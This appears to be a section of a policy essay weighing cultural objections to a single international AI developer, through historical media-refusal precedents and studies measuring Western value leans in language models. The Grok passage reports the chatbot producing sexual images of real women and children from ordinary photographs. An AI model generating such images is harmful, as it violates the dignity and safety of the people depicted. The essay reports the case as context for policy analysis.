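Governments have resisted foreign news, films and television for most of a century, using five main methods. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow some and rule out others.

| Form of refusal | What the state does | Position under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Banning use | Blocks a product for everyone, or keeps it out of schools and offices | Open to any country, which would lose only the use of the models |
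| Requiring prior consent | Admits a foreign supplier only on agreed terms | A country could set terms, and the project could decline them |
| Reserving a share | Sets a minimum for local work, such as songs on the radio | Possible for models below the training limit |
| Funding a rival | Pays for a domestic alternative | Possible below the limit, but non-members could not buy frontier chips |
| Keeping the right to build | Declines to sign away the option of making the technology, whether or not it ever does so | Members give it up above the limit, and a non-member that uses it loses its AI trade |

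Objecting to a single AI developer requires claiming a right to build AI, because a monopolist could accept bans, consent rules and quotas and still be the only developer. The precedents therefore support the objection more strongly where states claimed a right to make a technology than where they only kept one out.

### Satellite television and resolution 37/92

By the early 1970s engineers expected satellites to send television straight to household aerials. A government could license a transmitter on its own soil or stop film at the border, but it could do little about a signal from orbit. The UN had always made its rules on outer space by consensus. After a subcommittee negotiated over this issue for ten years without reaching one, the states that wanted restrictions forced a vote in November 1982.

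The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (resolution 37/92, 1982) endorse everyone's right to receive information and call for "due respect to the political and cultural integrity of States". A state planning a satellite television service must notify the countries meant to receive it and consult any that ask. It may start the service only on the basis of agreements or arrangements. The rule exempts signals that unavoidably spill over a border.

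Latin American delegates argued most openly on cultural grounds, in speeches recorded in the UN General Assembly's *100th Plenary Meeting* (1982). Colombia's delegate saw in satellite broadcasting "the greatest danger of the export of culture" imaginable. Ecuador's delegate argued that freedom of information must include choice, and that a population saturated with satellite broadcasts has no choice except to switch off the set. Chile's delegate said consultation was the least a sovereign nation could expect on matters that might affect its cultural and political identity. He also regretted that the text did not clearly establish a requirement for prior consent, although Mexico's delegate stated for the record that he interpreted it as doing so.

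The Assembly adopted the principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The Soviet bloc, China and most of Africa, Asia and Latin America voted in favour. Of the nine countries MacAskill names as founders, five voted against (the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan), three abstained (Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and South Korea was not yet a UN member.

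Some of this opposition concerned procedure. France, which had voted against the text in committee but abstained in the final vote, said it could have accepted the content with reservations but not the decision to put it to a vote. Others objected to the substance, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 34th Meeting* (1982). The American delegate argued that prior consent would give every government, including totalitarian ones, a veto over what its people could watch. He also thought the danger was remote, because nobody would invest in such a system without protected frequencies. Sweden's delegate said some of the principles conflicted with his country's constitutional protection of broadcasters. The Dutch delegate accepted that every community has a right to "express and preserve its own personality", but thought the draft favoured the state over the individual.

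The resolution was not binding, and broadcasters soon bypassed it. In 1991 Star TV, a Hong Kong company, began sending programmes across much of Asia from an ordinary communications satellite. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993. In 1994 Rupert Murdoch, who had bought Star, dropped the BBC's news channel from its service to China. China's market was large enough to give it something like a right of prior consent, which a country of 10 million people could not have gained this way.

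Paragraph 5 of the principles has received less attention but is more relevant to the present dispute. Under it, every state has "an equal right to conduct activities" in satellite broadcasting, and access to the technology should be available without discrimination, on terms agreed by all concerned. The 107 states that voted in favour were asking to broadcast as well as to be consulted.

The history of Intelsat, MacAskill's own model, also bears on this right. Intelsat's members had to consult it before setting up a separate international system, but its findings were only recommendations, and European and Arab states later built regional networks. But when France and West Germany built their two Symphonie satellites in the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch them only for experimental use, so that they would not compete with Intelsat. This was one reason European governments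 paid for their own launcher, Ariane. Their motives were mainly commercial and strategic, but the episode resembles MacAskill's restriction on chips because the formal freedom to build was of little use to countries that depended on a rival for an essential part.

### The MacBride report

The satellite vote was part of a larger campaign by governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, which stood outside both Cold War blocs, for a New World Information and Communication Order. In the 1970s four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most international news, so a Nairobi newspaper might cover Ghana with a report written for readers in London.

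UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gave the question to a sixteen-member commission led by Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister. The commission's goals, set out in *The MacBride Report* (1980), included "more reciprocity in information exchange" and "less dependence in communication flows". It wanted poorer countries to have their own news agencies, broadcasters and trained journalists. It also called for an end to censorship and declined to endorse the licensing of journalists, which some governments wanted.

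The report mostly recommended building capacity. The UN General Assembly praised it in similar terms in 1982 and linked participation in world communication to a country's ability to produce its own messages. But many of the campaign's supporters ran the press in their own countries, and Western governments and publishers suspected that a new order would protect ministers from reporters. A government that complains about Reuters may want its citizens to hear a wider range of views, or it may want them to hear only the government's.

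The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and the United Kingdom a year later. McPhail (1987), in *Electronic Colonialism*, attributes both departures to the New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO), but the United States gave equal weight to mismanagement in its letter of withdrawal. UNESCO lost about a quarter of its budget when the United States left. Nordenstreng (2010), in *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, recalls that UNESCO moved on to other subjects and let the MacBride Report go out of print. A programme for small languages inside MacAskill's project would face a similar risk, since the United States would hold most of the equity.

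### The 2005 convention and the limits of trade law

Reserving a share of airtime or screen time for local work has been the most durable method. Since 1996 France has required many radio stations to give 40% of their popular-music airtime to songs in French, though it has since relaxed the rule for some. European Union law calls for broadcasters to give most of their time to European works where practicable. Such quotas keep an audience for local work while leaving foreign work available, but trading partners can press governments to weaken them. In 2006, to open trade talks with the United States, South Korea cut the number of days on which cinemas had to show Korean films from 146 to 73 a year.

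France and Canada led a campaign to give these policies a basis in international law. In October 2005, UNESCO's members adopted the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions by 148 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it. The convention recognises each state's right to protect cultural expressions in its territory and lists permissible measures, including quotas, subsidies and public institutions. Under Article 20, parties must take the convention into account when they interpret other treaties, but it does not change their rights and obligations under those treaties.

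It is uncertain how the convention would apply to AI. It defines cultural expressions as the product of human creativity, so it plainly covers an Azerbaijani novel and probably a subsidy for putting such novels into a training set. It may not cover a chatbot's advice about an elderly parent.

Two years after the vote, the United States challenged, at the World Trade Organization (WTO), China's rule that only approved state-owned companies could import books, films, recordings and similar products. China argued that the rule was necessary to protect public morals, a ground that trade law recognises, because the importers also screened the content. A WTO panel rejected this argument in August 2009, according to *WTO Rules Against Chinese Trade Restrictions on Books, DVDs, Music, and Films* by the CECC, a US congressional commission that monitors China. The Appellate Body largely upheld the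 panel's decision in December 2009, according to the Taiwanese trade-law bulletin 經貿法訊 (2010).

The Appellate Body accepted that China could invoke public morals, but found that it could protect them less restrictively if the government did all the screening itself and let other companies import whatever passed. China could therefore still refuse films it found objectionable, but could no longer reserve the import business for its own firms. The UNESCO convention did little to help China because the United States had never joined it and Article 20 leaves WTO obligations intact.

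The trade-law scholar Qin judged that to comply, China would have to restructure its censorship system, which it was apparently not prepared to do. In 2012 China and the United States settled the part of the dispute about films. China kept its censors but agreed to admit 14 more foreign films a year in formats such as 3D and to give their studios a larger share of ticket sales.

The ruling protects a state that refuses particular content better than one that favours its own suppliers. A ministry that screened a foreign model's answers would therefore have a stronger legal case than one that licensed only domestic developers, although much would depend on what the country had promised about digital services. The founders of a single developer could also write their own trade rules, as MacAskill's draft does.

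### Jeanneney and Google's library

In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan about 15 million books from five large libraries, four American and one British. Jean-Noël Jeanneney, a historian and head of the French national library, replied in *Le Monde* the next month and then in a short book, translated as *Google and the Myth of Universal Knowledge*. He welcomed digitisation and did not ask anyone to stop Google, but he expected the company to favour works in English and whatever suited advertisers, both in choosing which books to scan first and in ranking search results.

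His main example was the French Revolution. A reader who relied on British and American collections would read about brave English aristocrats and the Scarlet Pimpernel, and accounts of the guillotine would obscure the rights of man. Each book might be good, but the order in which the reader found them would distort the picture.

Jeanneney asked for a publicly funded European library with its own principles of selection. Six heads of state and government took up the idea in April 2005, and the European Commission opened Europeana in November 2008. More than half of its initial two million or so items came from France, which suggests that a common European institution could have an imbalance of its own. The collection has since grown to more than 50 million items. Europeana holds descriptions and links, while museums, archives and libraries keep the objects and decide what to contribute.

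Google carried on and has scanned over 40 million books. The city library in Lyon hired Google in 2008, and a year later Jeanneney's former library was in talks with the company, until a public outcry led the French government to promise €750 million for digitisation. Europeana, which needed nobody's permission, never displaced Google, but it gave readers a second route to the material and French librarians something to bargain with.

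### One code for Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters

Unicode is more like a shared model, because almost every computer uses it and nobody can easily opt out. Computers store each written character as a number. Until the 1990s countries used their own numbering, so a Japanese file opened on a Chinese machine could appear as nonsense. The Unicode Consortium, founded in 1991 by mostly American technology companies, set out to create a single numbering for every character in the world.

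Unicode's first design had room for 65,536 numbers, each of which could be assigned to a character. Chinese, Japanese and Korean all use characters of Chinese origin, and listing each country's set separately would have filled much of that room with near-duplicates. The Unicode Consortium and the International Organization for Standardization therefore agreed to merge the sets. Experts from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan worked on the merged list.

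1. If two characters differ in origin and meaning, they get separate numbers, however alike they look. 土 (earth) and 士 (scholar) differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer.
2. If they have the same origin but a different structure, they also stay apart. The traditional 國 (country) and the simplified 国 have different components inside the frame.
3. If one of the national standards used as sources already distinguished two forms, they stay apart, so that a file can be converted to Unicode and back without loss. Japan's standard listed several forms of the character for "sword", and all of them survived.
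4. Otherwise the forms share one number, and the font decides what the reader sees.

The character for "bone", 骨, falls under the last rule. A small corner inside its upper part sits on the left in mainland China and on the right in Japan, but both forms have the same number, 9AA8 in base 16. The 1992 list had 20,902 characters.

Many Japanese users objected to Unicode giving the Chinese and Japanese forms of a character the same number. A plain text file no longer recorded which country's form the writer meant, so a Japanese novel could appear with Chinese shapes on a device that used a Chinese font. The shared numbers also caused problems with names. Katsushika, a ward of Tokyo, and Katsuragi, a city near Nara, begin with the same character but write its lower part differently, and Unicode gave both forms one number. Critics also resented the role of American companies, even though the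 committees included East Asian experts. Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, used his TRON project to promote a rival code that kept the national character sets separate, but it found few users outside Japan.

One answer was to let web pages label the language of a passage, which tells the browser whether to use a Japanese or a Chinese font. In 1996 the Unicode Consortium expanded its code to more than a million numbers, making room for tens of thousands of rare characters. From 2007 it also registered variants of characters. A writer selects a variant by putting an invisible code after the character, so an official in Katsushika can record the local form. If the software ignores the invisible code, the reader sees the font's default shape.

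South Korea got a deeper change in 1996, when a new version of Unicode, at its request, included all 11,172 modern syllables of Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and moved the existing ones to new numbers. Files that used the old numbers broke, and the consortium then promised never to move a character again. That promise protects everyone's documents but also makes the original merger permanent.

Unicode supports the case for adapting a shared system, up to a point. Users could restore most of what they had lost without building a second code or getting the consortium's permission for each text. But they could do so because the missing information was small and well defined, a choice between known shapes. Anyone could also implement the standard free of charge, and national experts had seats in the decision-making bodies. An API customer would have neither advantage. Even with Unicode, the people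 of Katsushika still depend on every phone maker to support an addition that other people don't need for their own spelling.

### The blocking of Grok in January 2026

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines ordered a block on 16 January. People had been using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. The blocks look at first like refusals of foreign AI on cultural grounds, because Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities and the Philippines is mainly Catholic.

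The governments gave other reasons. Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's communications minister, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' security, according to ANTARA, the national news agency. VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X* reports that another official in her ministry cited privacy and the right to one's own image. SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Philippine authorities relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act.

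Malaysia came closest to giving a cultural reason. TechNode Global (2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator objected to "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones, and had cited Section 233 of the country's communications law in notices to the company. Standards of decency vary between cultures, and Fortune (2026) notes that both Malaysia and Indonesia have strict rules against online pornography. However, Malaysian and Western opinion do not differ much on sexual images of children, or of women who never agreed to them.

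Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, rejects religious conservatism as the explanation for the blocks. She points out that other conservative societies faced the same images and took no comparable action, and that these three governments had experience blocking gambling and pornography sites. Her comparison does not rule out religion as one cause among several, but the conditions for restoring access support her reading. The Philippines announced on 21 January that it would restore access after the developer promised to remove the image-manipulation tools, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Malaysia required effective safeguards, Michigan Public (2026) reports. None of the reported demands concerned Grok's languages or its views on family, religion or politics.

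Turkey is a better example of a cultural refusal, though a less attractive one. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. The order protected the head of government as well as a people's beliefs, and citizens who wanted to read the posts had no say in which of these reasons justified blocking them.

### How a model differs from a broadcast or a catalogue

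A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, so a regulator can record it, count it and argue about it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private. Quotas are hard to apply to chatbots because there is no sensible way to require that 40% of a paragraph about elderly parents be Azerbaijani. Censors also can't view the answers in advance, as China's could with films. A ministry can test a model on thousands of sample questions, but the results will only be estimates of how it tends to answer, and an update may change those tendencies.

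Ecuador's argument about a captive audience fits chatbots less well. Users choose their questions, can ask more, and can tell the system to assume a different way of life. Ecuadorian television viewers in 1982 had no such control over a programme. This flexibility is the best reason to think that there is less need to resist a shared model than a shared television channel. However, people consult chatbots about their own decisions. Hasanov's chatbot recommends a nursing home for the user's mother, whereas a drama about an American nursing home shows how somebody else lives.

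Jeanneney's worry about ranking applies more strongly to language models. A poorly ordered catalogue still shows titles and authors, and a suspicious reader can go to the second page. A model often merges its sources into one fluent answer, and a reader who does not already know about Danton cannot notice that he is missing. Some chatbots now cite web pages, which restores part of what a catalogue offers, but the model still determines which pages appear and how the answer is framed.

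AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, have no close counterpart among older media. An agent might fill in a benefits form, book a carer or write the software for a school. The model's assumptions can then take effect without anyone reading or believing them. If it books a carer because it treats professional care as the normal choice, the family learns of the assumption when the carer arrives. Refusal also becomes harder once a state depends on an agent. Indonesia could block Grok in a day because little depended on it, but a government that ran its benefits office on a foreign agent would have to replace the agent first.

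The precedents offer the least support for a right to build one's own systems. No treaty prevented France from scanning its own books or Sakamura from designing his own code, and the 107 states wrote an equal right to broadcast into their 1982 text. But a state that wants to train a frontier model despite an international limit would have to answer the argument that the model might cause a catastrophe, and none of these governments faced a safety argument like that.

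## Whether an AI model carries the values of one culture

The cultural objection assumes that no model is culturally neutral. Hasanov's example of the elderly parent makes this plausible, but one answer from one chatbot cannot show that models lean the same way on many subjects. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this lean, usually by asking models survey questions written for people.

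### Four meanings of embedded values

"Embedded values" can refer to at least four properties of a model. They have different causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

The training text may over-represent some ways of life, so the model's most likely continuations reflect the habits of the people who wrote most of it. In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024), Naous and colleagues gave models Arabic sentences with a gap to fill and found that they often favoured Western names, foods and drinks, even when the sentence described an Arab setting. Writing in Arabic did not prevent this, perhaps because a lot of Arabic text online is about Western subjects.

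A model can contain information about many cultures and still answer like a member of one by default. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how three models represent 43 countries internally. Countries whose people report similar values tended to have similar representations, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.52 depending on the model. But a model also has a default answer, which it gives when nobody names a country. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o's default was 10, far from the average answer in most countries.

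Refusals can also express values. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declined to answer the same question, and another about abortion, in all 30 wordings that Nguyen and Ahmad tried. AceGPT, a model with extra training for Arabic speakers, would not answer a question about national pride. Whatever the cause, the two models refuse different questions, and users in different countries would find different refusals strange.

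A model can describe a disputed event in one side's terms without stating anything false. The main city of Nagorno-Karabakh is Khankendi in Azerbaijani and Stepanakert in Armenian. More than 100,000 Armenians left the region after an Azerbaijani offensive in September 2023, and a model can write that they "left", "fled" or "were driven out". Readers in Baku and Yerevan would each object to at least one of these wordings. A model can also change a text's framing when it summarizes it. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson 2026), a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, documents cases in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, altered or inverted the values in texts that researchers gave it.

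Most published studies measure defaults, because survey scores are easy to collect and compare. Framing is much harder to measure, though it may matter more to a school that uses a model to teach history.

### Putting survey questions to a model

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in many countries the same questions about family, religion, work and politics. Its seventh wave surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. To test a model, researchers give it the same questions and answer options, usually many times each, and compare its answers with those of the survey respondents.

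*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses the question "How important is God in your life?", which people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. A model that always answered 5 would be 2.2 points above the Chinese average, 1.4 below the Slovak and 1.7 below the American, so by this measure it would be closest to Slovakia.

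Averages can mislead, however. In a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, the average is 5.5. The model looks only half a point away, although it is four or five points from every person in the country. Many researchers therefore compare the whole spread of answers, using the Wasserstein distance. This treats each set of answers as a pile of earth along the scale and measures how far one would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. If F(k) is the share of answers at k or below, the distance is

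W = |F_people(1) − F_model(1)| + |F_people(2) − F_model(2)| + … + |F_people(9) − F_model(9)|

In the divided country, F_people is 0.5 at every step from 1 to 9. F_model is 0 up to step 4 and 1 from step 5 onwards. The two differ by 0.5 at each of the nine steps, so the total distance is 4.5 points. Dividing by 9, the largest distance possible, gives 0.5 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

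Real results can resemble this invented case. Czolgowski and Iyasele told Bielik, a Polish model, to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. It chose 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of such men in the survey chose 10. The distance between the model's answers and the men's was 0.365, or about 3.3 points per answer. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found the same pattern more widely, with models' answers for every country bunched near the middle of almost every scale.

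Bielik was instructed to play a particular person. A researcher can also ask a model to predict other people's answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, asks for the probability of each answer among adults in Argentina in 2017. Both methods test what a model can reproduce on request, so a researcher who wants to measure its default answers has to leave the country out of the prompt.

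*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of four models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, to 101 questions with those of people in 13 countries. The average distance between the models' default answers in English and the human answers was between 0.31 and 0.37. Part of this distance is unavoidable, since a single answer cannot match everyone in a population whose members disagree. But asking in the local language hardly helped. It moved Gemini's answers 0.012 closer to those of the language's speakers and Qwen's 0.034 further away.

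### Early evidence of a Western lean

Three early studies established the usual view that models lean towards the West. In one of them, from 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, compiled 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not necessarily bring the model's answer closer to the views of that language's speakers.

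The same year, Atari and colleagues found in *Which Humans?* that language models resembled a country's people less closely in their psychology as the country's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70. The paper popularised the claim that models are "WEIRD", an acronym from psychology for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024), Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of the world's cultures. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel designed the map, which uses answers to ten survey questions to place each country on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations.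 All five models were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and furthest from the group the map calls African-Islamic.

### Are the answers an artefact of the test?

Critics reply that the answers depend so much on the test that they reveal little about the model. Röttger and colleagues made this case in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements that researchers had used to place models on the left or right. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the quiz's options. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose, and differently again when they could write freely, as they do for ordinary users. Answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrases of the question.

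Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found the same weakness in tests of culture. They gave five leading models survey questions with the answer options in a different order, or asked for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 of the scale, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently according to nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between saving people from different countries. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, which undermines the claim that the model had a stable ranking of nationalities. But models also face forced choices in ordinary use. Users often ask for a single recommendation, and an agent arranging help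 for an elderly parent has to either book a carer or not.

Johnson goes further, arguing that a model contains no hidden answer for a survey to find and that the prompt helps produce its output. But people's answers also vary with the wording and the options offered, so survey researchers keep the wording the same in every country and look for differences that persist. If a model leans the same way under many wordings, that is a fact about how it behaves, even if no belief lies behind it.

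Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether the lean persists by putting Tao and colleagues' ten questions to twelve models in 30 wordings, which varied the tone and the description of the respondent. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation from rewording and chance was larger than the differences between models. A change of tone alone moved one model 2.4 units across the map, about the distance between some countries, so a model's exact position on the map means little.

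The general direction held up much better. Two models refused too many questions to appear on the map, and the other ten, some of them Chinese, were all in the half that stands for self-expression. Friendly and combative wordings tended to push the group further in that direction. Nguyen and Ahmad's measure of noise tests whether researchers can tell models apart, so a poor result doesn't rule out a shared lean. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English and warn that the lean may come partly from the test itself. Wedgwood and colleagues could not bring answers closer by changing the language, which makes that explanation less likely, at least for their four models.

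Khan and colleagues ask for robustness checks on such tests but do not regard them as "fundamentally invalid". A common lean in one broad direction remains after their criticism. That is enough for the first premise of the cultural objection, which does not depend on knowing whether a model is closer to Denmark or to New Zealand.

### The April 2026 audit of personal advice

People ask chatbots for advice much more often than they ask them to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tests this advice directly. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, wrote ten dilemmas that each end with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, much like Hasanov's example, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support at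 home.

He put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For nine countries he used three versions of each dilemma: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. For the United States he used only English, without the sentence. This gave 840 answers, 810 for the nine countries and 30 for the United States.

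Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted an "anchor", a World Values Survey figure meant to represent local opinion on the same scale. A positive result means the advice was more individualist than the anchor.

The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and India's was +0.82. Only Japan's gap was reversed, at −0.43, which he attributes to old stereotypes of Japan in the training text. The widest gaps by topic were for the wife's career (+1.85) and an arranged marriage (+1.78). On whether to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the anchors (−0.26).

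Naming the user's country usually made the advice more collectivist. Switching to the local language while still naming the country had a small effect, making Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's less so.

These results have serious weaknesses, beginning with the scoring. No human rated any of the answers. The two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Both judges were also given the user's supposed country, which could have affected how they scored the same advice. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may share the lean of the models under test. That could distort the results in either direction. For example, a judge with an individualist lean might score individualist advice as balanced.

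The anchors are a bigger problem because Jeripity Venkata identifies the survey questions he used by number, and four of the five numbers belong to questions on other subjects in the World Values Survey's questionnaire.

| Question | Label in the audit | What the survey asks | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life | Seeking therapy; missing a religious event for work |
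| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence you have in the government | Leaving a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender | How much confidence you have in universities | Wife's career |

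The released data use the same question numbers. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue lists Q45 as respect for authority in its *World Values Survey* (2024) entry for the United States, and Q75 as confidence in universities in its *World Values Survey* (2023) entry for Germany. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the question about divorce as Q185.

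The figures suggest that the audit used the wrong data, not just the wrong labels. On "divorce", it gives Germany 2.35 and South Korea 3.67, although Germans are generally more accepting of divorce than South Koreans. On "authority", China is at the collectivist end of the scale and Mexico at the individualist end, as one would expect if the question were about trust in government. The largest gaps by topic therefore probably compare advice about marriage and work with opinions on authority and universities. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o check which of the five variables suited each dilemma, but this did not test whether the variables matched their labels.

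Several anchors are also too extreme to be national averages on the original scales. Jeripity Venkata explains Japan's anchor of 5.00 for religion as an average at the very end of the scale, but that would require every Japanese respondent to say that religion was not at all important. The conversion probably stretched the differences between countries to fill the range from 1 to 5. Japan's anchor is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those could have counted as too individualist for Japan. Nigeria's anchor is 1.00 or 1.09 for the same four, so almost any advice would have counted as too individualist for Nigeria.

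Averaging the published figures separates what the models advised from what the anchors contributed.

| Country | Average score of the advice | Average anchor | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Nigerian and Japanese users got fairly similar advice, and most of the difference between their results comes from the anchors. The judges considered the advice to Indian users almost perfectly balanced, although a gap of +0.82 suggests otherwise. A third of the Nigerian answers came from English prompts that never mentioned Nigeria, so the models had no cue to adapt those answers to the country.

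The paper also has smaller faults. It reports seven languages but lists nine, relies on machine translation, and uses only ten dilemmas. In one worked example, it gives India's anchor for the wife's career as 2.08, which is India's average over all five questions, while the full list gives 1.00.

The dilemmas also favour individualist advice. The student hates the degree "deeply", and the wife says she does not want to give up her career. A Nigerian aunt who valued family duty might still tell this student to change course. The survey records people's general views, not what they would say to an unhappy relative, so a better audit would put the same dilemmas to advisers in each country. It would also use survey questions that match the dilemmas more closely. Q38 in the World Values Survey asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

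With the anchors set aside, the judges still rated the average advice as individualist in eight of the nine countries outside the United States, from 3.65 for China to 4.22 for Germany. This modestly supports the view that the lean extends from survey answers to advice. The gap sizes, including the headline +0.76, are not reliable enough to use.

### Whether a neutral model is possible

Measurements can show that current models lean toward one culture's values, but the first premise is about every model, including those not yet built. A single developer could promise to remove this bias. To keep that promise, it would need to decide what counts as a neutral answer. Three obvious candidates are saying nothing, balancing the available views, and following the user's own norms.

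Many people would rather a chatbot did not tell them how to vote, and a developer can prevent that with little loss, but someone has to decide which other subjects the chatbot should avoid. Llama 3.1-8B refused to judge homosexuality and abortion but answered when asked how important God is. Treating gay people's lives as too controversial to discuss is itself a judgement in a country where they marry and raise children, though a frank answer would look like an intervention in a country that imprisons them.

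Silence also affects the person who asks. If the model won't advise the newly married woman, she is left with the advice of her husband and both families. Some views of marriage may favor that outcome, but the developer would be relying on one of those views, or on the principle that a foreign company should leave local pressures as they are. An agent that has to complete a task may not be able to stay silent.

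A developer that wants a balanced model has to decide whose views to count and how much weight to give them. On the earlier question about God, the average answer is 5.3 if China, Slovakia and the United States count equally, but about 3.6 if they are weighted by population, because China dominates. Equal weighting is in some sense fair to peoples, while population weighting is fair to individuals, and the choice between them resembles the dispute over votes in MacAskill's project. A developer could present the full range of answers instead of an average, but it would still have to decide which views to include and which to put first.

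An answer at the midpoint of a scale can still be a moral position. GPT-4o's "no preference" between lives in different countries implies that nationality does not affect the worth of a life. Most people would want a model to give this answer, though someone who thinks a rescuer should save compatriots first would disagree. The answer is good because equality is a good principle, not because it falls in the middle of the scale.

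Hasanov's example shows a deeper problem with balanced answers. A model could give an Azerbaijani family a list with care at home, a visiting nurse and a residential home, and describe the merits of each. Hasanov would still object, because his complaint was that the family does not see care as a choice among services, and even an even-handed list presents a duty as an option. Such a list fits Kymlicka's premise that a good life is a chosen one, but many of the cultures Kymlicka wants to protect do not share that premise.

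A user's country or language is a poor guide to their norms. This makes it hard to build a model that follows each user's own norms, which would otherwise seem to avoid these problems because the developer would not need a view of its own. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) notes that the World Values Survey represents a country's mainstream views rather than all of them, and *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) acknowledges that averaging can hide minorities. In China, 52% of respondents gave God the lowest possible importance, so a model that assumed this of every Chinese user would be wrong about nearly half of them.

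Current models do not follow national norms very well. When Wedgwood and colleagues stated the user's country, the models' answers shifted on average by 0.15 to 0.17 of the scale, but came at most 0.04 closer to what people in that country say. Qwen's answers moved slightly further away. Wedgwood and colleagues also ask whether the answers should change at all, since a user who mentions a country has not asked the model to agree with most people there.

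Better information about a user's culture would not settle how a model should answer, because users often come with a conflict between norms. For example, a newly married woman may want to keep her job while her family thinks she should leave it. If the model follows her preference, it treats the individual as the authority on how she should live. If it follows the custom of her community, it gives that authority to the majority or to whoever speaks for it. Either way, the developer has taken a side in the conflict. A developer whose model follows custom would also have to decide when it should stop doing so, for example if a father asked for help forcing his daughter to marry.

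A defender of the single developer can argue for a weaker kind of neutrality. Liberal philosophers distinguish neutral effects from neutral justification. A law against noise at night restricts a religion with midnight bells more than others, but a government can defend it without claiming that the religion is false. Similarly, a developer could adopt only rules it can justify without assuming that one culture's way of life is superior. A rule against helping with forced marriage might meet this standard because it protects people in every culture from violence, but a rule that treats care homes as the normal choice probably would not.

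This standard is worth having, and it would remove some of the defaults that people complain about. It would not settle all the others, because on many questions several defaults would meet the standard and the model needs one. Kymlicka similarly argues that a state can do without an official church but not without a language for its schools and courts, and that whichever language it picks will help the people who speak it. Switzerland's federal government handles this by working in several languages. A developer could likewise maintain several sets of defaults, but someone would still have to decide how many there should be and which communities would write them.

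## What a single developer would mean for languages

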